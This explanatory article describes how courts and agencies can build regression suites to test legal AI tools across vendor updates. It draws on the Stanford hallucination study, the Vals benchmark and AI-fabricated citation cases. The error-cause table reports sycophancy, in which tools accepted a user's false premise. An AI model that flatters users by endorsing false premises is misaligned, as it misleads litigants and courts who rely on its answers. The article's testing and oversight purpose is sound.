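# Regression test suites for legal AI tools in courts and agencies: legal reasoning, citation accuracy and hallucination

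## What a regression suite for a legal AI tool tests

A regression suite is a fixed, versioned set of test items for comparing a tool's results before and after an update. A regression is something the tool did correctly before the update and does wrongly after it. Software engineers have long kept such suites, often to check that bugs they fixed have not returned. Courts and government agencies now have a use for them too, because they rely on AI tools that answer legal questions, cite authority and draft text, and vendors keep changing those tools.

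### Who uses these tools

Federal judges are the best-surveyed group. In December 2025 researchers put questions about AI to 502 randomly chosen judges and got 112 replies, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Of the judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the main use, at 30%. Just 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents that go into a case file, as LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the overall findings. (Judges with strong feelings about AI may also have been likelier to answer.)

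Some judges use AI for more than research. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes a federal judge in Texas who has an AI tool build a timeline of each case and sometimes draft the ruling after he has made his decision. In March 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a year-long pilot of Learned Hand, an AI tool made for judges. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel* (2025) announced a contract that gives more than 25,000 people in the federal judiciary access to the company's AI research products.

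Nevada's employment department has bought a Google-run tool that reads the file of an unemployment appeal, checks the relevant state law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must then approve. The department first tried it on old appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in early 2026 that the tool sometimes relied on the wrong Nevada law or missed documents in the file. The department's director said his staff had fixed both problems. Both are good candidates for a regression suite, since the next update could undo the fixes.

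Members of the public mostly meet these tools as chatbots on court websites. They often have no lawyer who would notice a wrong answer.

### What a false authority costs

In September 2025 a trial court in Clayton County, Georgia, refused a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. A prosecutor had written most of the court's order using AI software and had not checked the citations it produced. Nine of them were to cases that do not exist or do not support the point. On 5 May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court threw out the order in *Payne v. State* (Justice Land, 2026). It suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers, which delayed Payne's appeal.

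A regression suite can show a court, before an update goes live, whether the new version invents authority where the old one did not. It would not have kept the errors out of that order, because nobody had looked up the cases.

Payne's case is one of many. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and Charlotin had counted 1,398 by May 2026. By November the total had passed 2,000, with more than 800 involving licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records.

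These are counts of court decisions, so they rise when more people use AI and when judges get better at spotting fakes, even if the tools improve. The database is good evidence that errors reach courts and that courts punish them. But most entries do not identify the tool, and there is no field for its version, so the database provides no evidence of how often updates cause those errors.

### The parts that can change

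A legal AI tool has several layers. A language model writes the text. The vendor adds standing instructions, called prompts, to each user's question. A retrieval step searches a legal database for relevant documents. A citation linker turns case references into links and may check them against a citator, a service that shows whether later decisions have overruled, reversed or limited a case.

A single legal AI product can depend on several companies. Thomson Reuters (2026) built the latest version of CoCounsel Legal, its AI assistant, on a software kit from the AI company Anthropic. The assistant draws on the Westlaw and Practical Law databases and on KeyCite, the company's citator, and a separate feature checks whether a cited source supports a given assertion. LexisNexis (2025) added a default setting called Best Fit to its rival product, Protégé General AI. Best Fit picks a model for each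 task from a menu that includes models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A clerk who keeps the default does not choose the model and may not notice when the menu changes.

The tool can change without the court doing anything. It can also change without the vendor doing anything, because the vendor's supplier can change the underlying model. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, point out that by November 2023 OpenAI had twice replaced the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo in ways that developers using it could not see. Suppliers also retire old models on a schedule, which forces a switch whether or not the new model suits the job.

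The layers also interact, so a vendor who swaps only the model has in effect changed what the prompts do. Ma et al. tested four wordings of the same instruction for labelling online comments as toxic or not. On one of their two sets of comments, a detailed prompt worked best until the newest model, with which it fell 8.7 percentage points behind a prompt with worked examples.

The legal database changes every time a court publishes an opinion, so some of the tool's answers should change too. Every item in the suite has a date so that testers can distinguish these changes from regressions.

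### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the tool first fetches documents and the model then writes an answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare it to an open-book exam. Without RAG, a language model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* answers from what it absorbed in training, which works for a famous case but may produce a plausible invention for an obscure one. With RAG, the tool looks up the case and gives the model the record along with the question. This helps a lot, but every step can introduce an error. The search usually ranks passages by how similar their text is to the question, and a close match can still come from the wrong state or decade, or state a rule to which an exception applies. Even when given the right passage, the model may instead apply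 a rule it saw more often in training. An update to the search step can therefore break an answer even if the model hasn't changed.

### How a suite differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test that people run the same way on every model, usually to rank the models or track progress over time. A court uses a regression suite, which might even contain the same questions, to compare one tool with its earlier version, item by item.

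Nevada's contract required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judged nine in ten decisions to be correct. Suppose the department keeps 100 old appeals as a test set. The old version of the tool gets 90 right, and an updated version gets 92 right, so the update meets the contract and improves the overall score. But the new version's eight errors could all be on appeals that the old version decided correctly. The overall score would not show these eight new failures, because they would be offset by ten new passes.

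Nevada's own account of the project, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, lists consistent application of the law across all cases as one of the project's aims. An update to the tool could undermine that aim, because two people with the same facts could get different draft rulings if one appealed the week before the update and the other the week after.

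An update that improves a model overall can still break answers it used to get right. In the comment-labelling experiment, Ma and colleagues treated each pair of five OpenAI models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong, and 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy still broke at least one correct answer. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports the same pattern when one model replaces another from the same family, with more of these flips where the overall improvement was small. A court would be most tempted to accept a minor update like that without testing. These models are old and none of the tasks was legal, so the percentages do not carry over to a 2026 research tool, but the problem remains. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies such flips in newer work and, as its title indicates, finds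 no general-purpose warning sign for which answers will break. Finding them therefore requires running the test items.

Ma and his co-authors argue that models flip individual answers too often for each one to be treated as a pass-or-fail test. They would group items into slices and raise an alarm only when a slice's score drops past a threshold. Regressions can cluster, and a court should want to know where. In one of their datasets, 90% of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. But a legal suite is small enough for a lawyer to read every new failure. At their rate of 10.9%, a suite of 200 items would produce about 22. A failure such as a wrong filing deadline would matter even if it were the only one. It seems better to read every new failure and also count them by group.

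### One item, before and after an update

A test item is one question or task and everything needed to grade it. The gold answer is the one experts have set in advance as correct, and the as-of date is the day someone last confirmed the law behind that answer. The item below is invented but uses real law.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | On 1 June 2026 a federal district court entered judgment against a woman who had sued the Social Security Administration over her benefits. How long does she have to file a notice of appeal? |
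| Jurisdiction | Federal courts, civil cases |
| Gold answer | 60 days from entry of judgment (until 31 July 2026), because a federal agency is a party |
| Authority | Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(B) |
| As-of date | 1 November 2026 |
| Grading rule | Pass only if the answer gives 60 days and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B) or the matching statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2107(b) |
| Old version's answer | She has 60 days from the entry of judgment under Rule 4(a)(1)(B). |
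| New version's answer | She has 30 days from the entry of judgment under Rule 4(a)(1)(A). |
| Verdict | New failure |

The error in the new answer is easy to miss. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists, the link to it works, and it sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but it does not govern a case against a federal agency. The answer is both incorrect and misgrounded, meaning that it cites a source that does not govern the question. Either fault makes it a hallucination under the Stanford definition discussed in the next section. If the woman files on 10 July, a law clerk who trusts the new version will conclude that she is too late, although the deadline is still three weeks away.

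The as-of date matters here as well, because amendments to the federal rules normally take effect on 1 December. Somebody should recheck this item before the next run. If the rule has changed, the gold answer may be out of date and the tool's answer might be right.

### Why comparing the text does not work

A regression suite for a language model can't automate these checks by flagging every answer that differs from a saved one, though programmers test websites in a similar way. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) observes that the same prompt never returns exactly the same text twice, so the suite would flag every item.

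Measuring how similar the two texts are does not solve the problem, because a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. In the example, the new answer is wrong but matches the old one almost word for word; only the number and one letter of the citation differ. Suppose the new version had instead written, "Because her opponent is a federal agency, the deadline is sixty days after judgment; see 28 U.S.C. § 2107(b)." That answer is correct, but it shares hardly a phrase with the old one and would get a lower similarity score.

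The court compares each answer with the gold answer point by point, then compares the old version's grades with the new version's. In this example, it checks whether the answer gave 60 days and whether it cited a provision that governs the case. A program can settle the first question and much of the second. Longer answers are harder to grade. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* grades multiple-choice items by matching the chosen option and computer code by running it, but neither method works for a paragraph about whether a precedent controls. A lawyer has to grade that paragraph, or a model whose grading a lawyer has checked. Because answers vary by chance from one run to the next, one changed grade on a single run is weak evidence that the tool has become better or worse.

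### Three families of items

**Settled cases** are questions that a court has already answered, such as what a known decision held, who won, or how an old file with a recorded outcome should come out. Nevada's old appeals belong here, as does part of the testing at a Florida trial court, whose chief judge told Wu that it was trying AI tools on both old and active cases. Even basic facts about a decision are worth testing. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew a ruling that, among other errors, described motions to dismiss as denied when the courts had granted them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A temporary assistant had reportedly used AI on the draft.

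**Statutory questions** are about what the written law of a particular place requires on a particular date. The appeal deadline above is similar, since it comes from a written rule. The typical mistake is a true statement about the wrong provision or the wrong state. If the tool serves people across the country, one question can become fifty test items, one for each state.

**Citation checks** apply to the authorities in an answer, whatever the question was. A program can check whether a case exists by looking it up; Free Law Project's service matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million. Checking whether the case is still good law requires a citator. According to Hicks, only a careful read of the case will show whether it supports the point at hand. The existence check takes the least effort, so it is the most likely to end up in an automated suite, but a tool can pass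 it every time while citing real cases for things they never held.

Hicks also describes a kind of mistake that fits none of these families. In tests of AI-written briefs, strong models conceded points that the client did not need to concede, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief may be correct, and there is no gold answer to compare the brief with, so a lawyer who knows the case has to judge it.

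## The Stanford test of Westlaw, Lexis and Practical Law AI tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put 202 legal questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research. Their study, published in final form in 2025, found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers, depending on the tool. LexisNexis had promised linked citations free of hallucinations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval-augmented generation reduced hallucinations to nearly zero in Westlaw's tool.

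The study tested only one version of each tool, so it cannot show regressions. It is still useful for building a regression suite because it records what went wrong and has grading rules that a court could adopt almost unchanged.

### The tools and the questions

Lexis+ AI can search LexisNexis's whole collection of cases, statutes, rules and commentary. Of the two Thomson Reuters tools in the study, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only the practice guides that the company's lawyers write. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without access to any database.

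The researchers registered their questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. They later reworded a few for clarity, and leaving those out lowers the legal tools' hallucination rates by at most two percentage points. They tested Lexis, Practical Law and GPT-4 in March and April, and Westlaw in late May.

| Category | Questions | Example |
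|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Jurisdiction- or time-specific | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must an employer accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says that a pedestrian commits theft by blocking the sun from someone's solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure Inc.*? |

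The researchers pasted every question into the legal tools by hand, starting a new chat each time. LexisNexis's terms of service ban automated access. A court that wants to rerun 200 items after every update should make sure its contract allows automated runs.

The Stanford researchers held back a random half of the questions when they released the data. Once questions are public, a model may be trained on them, and a vendor can fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying problem. A court can guard against this by keeping a reserve set of test items that it withholds from the vendor and rarely runs.

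### How the graders labelled an answer

The graders first decided whether each answer was correct. Any false statement, even an irrelevant one, made the answer incorrect. A true but incomplete answer still counted as correct. If the tool declined to answer or answered a different question, the graders labeled the response a "refusal".

The graders then checked the citations, but only for correct answers. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, is correct but misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning and does not support the answer. "Yes" with no citation is correct but ungrounded. "No" is incorrect whatever it cites.

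These labels combine into three results:

- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect or misgrounded.

This definition of hallucination is broader than the one vendors tend to use. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a working citation to a real case written by another judge. Under a narrow definition that only checks whether the cited case exists, this answer contains no hallucination, but neither would those of a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. The broader definition suits courts better because misgrounded citations are harder to catch than invented ones.

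On false-premise questions, a reply that the tool could not *find* anything on the topic counted as correct, since there was nothing to find, but a reply that it could not *provide* anything counted as a refusal. In a regression suite, a vendor who changed one stock phrase could therefore turn a whole group of passes into failures. The grading rule for each item should state in advance whether such a change counts as a regression.

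One of three graders labelled each answer. A fourth person, who had only the written instructions, then regraded a sample of 48 answers and reached the same final result on 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after accounting for chance, was 0.77, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This level of agreement is good for legal work. Thomson Reuters (2025) reports that lawyers grading its AI's answers to more complex research questions disagree about 25% of the time. The company has two lawyers grade each answer and a third settle any conflict.

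Even the level of disagreement between graders in the Stanford test could make a comparison of two versions unreliable. If one lawyer grades the old version and another grades the new one, about 29 of 200 grades could differ even if the tool has not changed. The same lawyer should grade both answers to each item, without knowing which version wrote which.

### Results for each tool

The figures in early versions of the paper differ from those in the journal article by about a percentage point, and the article gives Westlaw's accuracy as both 41% and 42%. The percentages below come from the counts in the article's appendix.

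| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4, no database | 49% | 8% | 43% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis's hallucination rate and six for Westlaw's, so the difference between the two rates is too large to be due to chance.

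Practical Law's hallucination rate was about as low as Lexis's mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. Of its 74 complete answers, 34 (46%) were hallucinated, about the same share as for GPT-4 (47%) and Westlaw (44%) and more than double Lexis's 21%. An update that makes a tool answer more often could therefore increase both hallucinations and accurate answers, and counting only the hallucinations would make the update look purely harmful.

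### Why longer answers fail more often

Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis and 175 for Practical Law. One false statement fails an answer, so longer answers have more chances to fail.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that each separate claim in an answer has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with six claims then has a 1 − 0.97⁶ chance of containing at least one error, which is 17%. With ten claims it is 26%. Six to ten is roughly the ratio of Lexis's word count to Westlaw's, so on these assumptions length would explain a little over half of the gap between the two tools. The rest would come from Westlaw making more errors per claim. (The 3% is invented to match Lexis's rate, so this is only an illustration.)

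An update can raise the number of failures just by making the tool's answers longer. That should matter to a court, because someone has to check the extra text, but it is a different problem from getting the law wrong more often. Recording the length of each answer and the number of false statements would help to tell the two apart.

### Three errors in Westlaw's answers

*Robers v. United States* (2014) was about how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud owed the banks. The law gives an offender credit for any part of the property that the victim gets back. The Supreme Court held that the property was the money the banks had lent, so taking possession of a house did not count as getting that money back. Westlaw's answer cited *Robers* for the opposite rule. Comparing the answer with a gold answer that states the holding would reveal this error, but an existence check or a citator would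 not.

*Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) concerned the online world Second Life. According to Westlaw's answer, the court recognised users' full intellectual property rights in the things they made there, but the passage it cited only describes an announcement by Linden, the defendant. The tool had found the right case and the right passage, but the model attributed one side's position to the court. Another Westlaw answer stated that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected that argument. Opinions that set out a losing argument at length therefore make good test items.

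The third error was a claim in Westlaw's answer that *Davis v. State*, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision, had reversed *Millbrook v. United States* (2013). *Millbrook* is a US Supreme Court decision on when people can sue the federal government over the acts of its law enforcement officers. A state court cannot reverse the US Supreme Court on federal law, and *Davis* does not cite *Millbrook*. This type of error is easier to check for automatically, since a program could hold a list of which courts can reverse which.

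Practical Law also got *Millbrook* wrong. Its answer stated a limit on such lawsuits that the Supreme Court had rejected in that case, even though the guide the tool cited explains that the Court rejected it.

The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that its citator had flagged as bad law. If so, a program that runs every citation through a citator would find nothing wrong, because the overruled case isn't cited. A test suite should therefore count a missing citation for an important claim as a failure in itself.

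### Which part of the tool went wrong

The tools display the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could often work out a likely cause of a hallucination. Many hallucinations had more than one likely cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer relied on authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
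| The model reasoned badly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake (sycophancy) | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis's most common problem was search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude". The terms sound similar but are unrelated, and the doctrine concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. Another type of error is citing inapplicable authority, which includes overruled cases and cases from the wrong court or place. One Lexis answer about a bankruptcy deadline cited a case about a tax court deadline. Westlaw's main weakness was reasoning, as in *Bragg*.

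These differences suggest which test items to watch after an update. If a vendor replaces the language model, the most informative items are those where the tool already finds the right source and has to read it correctly. Questions with misleading near-synonyms matter more if the vendor rebuilds the search. A full suite needs both kinds because vendors do not always announce which part they changed.

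The researchers' explanations of the errors are partly guesswork, because they could not see which passages from each document reached the model. A court can still use their method by saving the list of retrieved documents with every answer. When an item that used to pass fails, someone can check whether the controlling authority is still on the list. If it is missing, the search probably caused the failure; otherwise, the model is the more likely cause.

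The low sycophancy figures are encouraging, and Lexis and Westlaw often corrected the user's mistake. But the study had only 22 false-premise questions, and Practical Law gave incomplete answers to 20 of them. A new model could also accept false premises more often than the old one, so it would be unwise to drop these questions from a suite.

### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the paper, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Practical Law for research it was not designed for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a large law firm, made the same point in a post quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The researchers replied that they had asked for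 the Westlaw tool and Thomson Reuters had refused, three times according to the journal article.

Thomson Reuters then gave the Stanford researchers access to Westlaw's AI tool, and they added it to the test within days. The objection was fair, but adding the tool did not help the company much, because Westlaw's tool was accurate twice as often as Practical Law's but also hallucinated twice as often.

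Thomson Reuters also objected to the study's questions. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it, and suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and his co-authors accept that their question set is not a representative sample. They made it hard on purpose, to test the claim that hallucinations were a solved problem.

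However, the mix of question types does not explain most of the gap between 42% and 90%. Without the false-premise and recall questions, Westlaw's accuracy on the remaining 150 questions is 45%. On plain requests to state a settled rule, such as the one about fair use, it is 55%. Westlaw did not exceed 70% on any type with at least ten questions. Customers' questions may be easier within each type, but the definition of an error probably matters too. The Stanford rules count a long, helpful answer with one wrong date as incorrect, just like an answer that is wrong throughout, while Thomson Reuters argues in its benchmarking advice that the first is far less harmful.

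The company has a point about severity, and a court's suite could record it by marking whether the false statement changes the answer. It is hard to give the 90% figure much weight, though. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors relied on unpublished internal data.

Thomson Reuters would also rather measure how often researchers reach the right answer after checking the tool's work, and how long that takes them. It compares two hypothetical systems, one that is right 92% of the time at first and 97% after 18 minutes of checking, and another that goes from 89% to 99.9% in 10 minutes. The second is better for a lawyer. But this comparison depends on somebody checking the answers, and a member of the public using a court chatbot usually can't.

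LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data pointed to a much lower hallucination rate. It defended its promise about citations by stressing the word "linked", and said that if a citation in Lexis+ AI has no link, the company could not validate it. It also said that a new version, released in late April 2024, had fixed many of the problems. The study's Lexis runs had ended by then, so it could not test that claim. A customer with a regression suite could have tested it by comparing results from March and May.

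### Grading by legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat a legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if the authority behind it:

- exists and supports the claim;
- applies in the right place and to the facts at hand;
- is current on the relevant date; and
- has the status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not pass as binding law.

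Their main example is again the federal appeal deadline, this time for someone who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. They point out that the wrong answer, 30 days, would pass many existing tests.

The Stanford definition already covers that error. The proposal adds a separate grade for each claim that could affect what the user does, and another for how the tool responds when it lacks the facts or the authority to answer fully. Depending on the case, the tool might give a narrower answer, ask a question, warn the user or decline. A tool that explains the general appeal process and asks who the other party is would do well. One that states an unsupported deadline as settled law would get zero for that part of the grade, however good the rest of the answer was.

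This seems right for tools that serve the public, but there is little evidence for it so far. In their pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz labelled 18 short answers to six questions, and they wrote all the answers themselves. They say their case would be weaker if the new labels rarely changed an evaluation's outcome, and nobody can tell that from invented answers. They estimate that labelling answers to 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and more if the questions are hard.

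A court could take an easier idea from the same paper and write test items in pairs that differ in one legally important fact. If the tool gives 60 days when the opponent is a federal agency and 30 days when it is a private company, it is probably applying the rule rather than repeating a familiar number.

### What later tests measured

The Stanford rates are for products as they were in spring 2024, and the researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even during the study. According to LLRX, LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released its current CoCounsel that August, so the study covers neither. The 17% and 33% rates therefore can't be taken as the error rate of a tool that a court is using in late 2026.

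Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published the largest later comparison of research tools in October 2025. For this report, *VLAIR* on legal research, it put 200 questions from law firms to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT, and later dropped one question because of an error. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Vals collected the tools' answers in July 2025, and at least two lawyers or law librarians scored each one without knowing where it came from.

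Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the cited authority 40% and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average of the three legal products, but they scored six points higher than it did on the quality of cited authority. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's score did not fall.

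The 80% in the Vals study and the 42% that Westlaw got a year earlier in the Stanford test measure different things. Vals gave up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with a minor factual error could still earn two, while the Stanford graders would have marked the same answer as hallucinated. Vals also told the tools where to look, for example by instructing them to search California primary law. The tools may well have improved a great deal, but these two studies can't show by how much.

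Some individual questions are more useful for a regression suite than the overall scores. One was whether California lets an investor undo a purchase when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood that this was about securities and got full marks. The AI products treated it as a real estate question or missed the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%. Another question was how many states require hospitals to use a standard form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three as of March 2025, but Colorado's law was due to lapse on 1 July, just before Vals collected the answers. ChatGPT found the two states whose laws were still in force. Without an as-of date, a grader could easily have marked that answer wrong.

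The Vals report has no figures for Westlaw, CoCounsel or Lexis. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted in, and a third vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis had also withdrawn from an earlier Vals study of other legal tasks, explaining that a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date. Such upgrades will keep making one-off benchmarks out of date.

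One court case suggests that misgrounding did not end with the 2024 products. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court blamed the lawyer for not checking it. A single brief cannot establish an error rate, but it shows why a suite for a current tool should test quotations as well as whether the cases exist.

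### Choosing how many items each category gets

Old error rates can still help a court decide where to put its test items. The appendix to the Stanford study gives these hallucination rates by category:

| Category | Lexis | Westlaw | Practical Law | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Jurisdiction- or time-specific | 19% | 41% | 26% | 29% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 15% |
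| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 11% |

If a court divided 100 items in proportion to the last column, it would write 29 general research questions, 37 on particular places or recent changes in the law, 20 with false premises and 14 on simple facts. It should then adjust those numbers to reflect the questions its staff ask and the harm a wrong answer would do.

The averages don't show how much the tools differ. On the 20 requests to state a settled rule, Lexis never hallucinated and Westlaw did so nine times. A court would therefore do better to run a first batch of questions on its own tool and use those results instead of the averages.

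A question can reveal a regression only if the old version of the tool passed it. Westlaw accurately answered only one of the ten questions about federal district courts' local rules, so those questions could have revealed at most one regression. A trial court that cares about its local rules would need to keep writing questions until the tool answered a decent number of them correctly. After a few updates, the court would also have its own record of which answers tend to go wrong, which would be a better guide than anything measured in 2024.

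## Settled cases as test questions, and the Rahimi answer that changed

A gold answer can become wrong within months of lawyers writing it. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be prohibited from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Magesh and colleagues listed this answer as a hallucination because the federal appeals court there had struck down the federal ban in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 21 June 2024, which made the tool's answer correct.

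### How the Rahimi answer changed

Zackey Rahimi was under a restraining order in Texas for allegedly assaulting his girlfriend when police investigating several shootings searched his home and found a pistol and a rifle. Federal law bans people under such orders from having guns. He pleaded guilty but argued that the ban violated the Second Amendment.

| Date | Decision | Is the federal ban valid in the Fifth Circuit? |
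|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The Fifth Circuit rejects Rahimi's appeal | Yes |
| March 2023 | The Fifth Circuit reconsiders and strikes down the ban | No |
| June 2024 | The Supreme Court reverses | Yes for some restraining orders, unclear for others |
| December 2024 | The Fifth Circuit decides *Perez-Gallan* | Yes, though individuals can still argue that it should not apply to them |

The Fifth Circuit changed its mind because of *Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision that requires the government to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. In *United States v. Rahimi*, Judge Wilson (2023) concluded that the ban did not fit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) upheld the ban, but only for orders in which a court has found that the person is a credible threat to a partner or child. The ban also covers orders that forbid physical force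 without such a finding, and the justices did not rule on that part. In *United States v. Perez-Gallan*, Judge Smith (2024) upheld it six months later. A court that corrected its gold answer in July 2024 would have had to correct it again in January 2025.

The tool's answer would still have counted as a hallucination after the Supreme Court's decision, but for a different reason. The Stanford graders checked citations only for correct answers, so in spring 2024 they had no need to check this answer's citation. Anyone regrading the answer in July 2024 would have marked it correct and then checked its citation, a Practical Law guide explaining that the Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional. Because the guide contradicts the answer, the label would have changed from incorrect to misgrounded.

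If the company's editors then updated the guide, the same answer with the same link would go from failing to passing. A court should therefore save a copy of each cited document along with the answer.

The researchers' reference answer was correct when they used it. Their last test runs ended on 27 May 2024, 25 days before the Supreme Court ruled in Rahimi, and they had chosen some questions because the law had recently changed. If someone reuses such a question months or years later to compare versions of a tool, the reference answer may no longer be correct.

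### Four conditions for a settled question

For the purposes of a test suite, a question is settled if a lawyer can confirm that:

- a court whose decisions bind in that jurisdiction has decided the exact point;
- no authority of equal rank conflicts with that decision;
- no higher court is reviewing the point, and the time to ask for review has run out; and
- no later statute has displaced the decision.

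The Rahimi question failed the third condition from the start. Fifteen days after the Fifth Circuit's decision came out, the government asked the Supreme Court to review it, and the justices heard argument in November 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Rahimi*. A 2024 Westlaw copy of the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Rahimi* (2023) has a yellow KeyCite warning flag with a note that the Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2023 to hear the case. A lawyer who checked KeyCite almost nine months later, when the Stanford researchers registered their questions, would have known that the answer might change.

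Lawyers should also check whether the same point is under review in other cases. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the truck driver, Litsson Perez-Gallan, in August 2023 because it was bound by its own *Rahimi* decision. After the Supreme Court reversed *Rahimi*, it threw out the Perez-Gallan ruling too.

In 2002, in *In re Arturo D.*, the California Supreme Court let police search a car without a warrant for a driver's identification or registration papers if the driver could not produce them. Justice Kruger wrote the 4–3 decision in *People v. Lopez* (2019) that ended warrantless searches for identification. The decision overruled *Arturo D.* only "[t]o the extent it created such an exception" (quoted in Techdirt's *California Supreme Court Closes Warrantless Vehicle Search Loophole*). The court noted in a footnote that searches for registration papers were not at issue.

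In the Stanford test, Lexis+ AI described the *Arturo D.* rule on identification as good law and cited *Lopez* for it. A test item should catch that mistake, but it needs to specify what the police were looking for. KeyCite's red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, so a program that marks wrong every answer citing a red-flagged case could reject a correct answer about registration papers.

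**Conflicting authority.** Contrary lower court rulings do not unsettle a question that a higher court has decided. In the researchers' test, Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on what employees must prove when they claim their employer punished them for taking family or medical leave. It cited a recent Eleventh Circuit decision that settles the question, but gave equal authority to older trial court rulings that went the other way.

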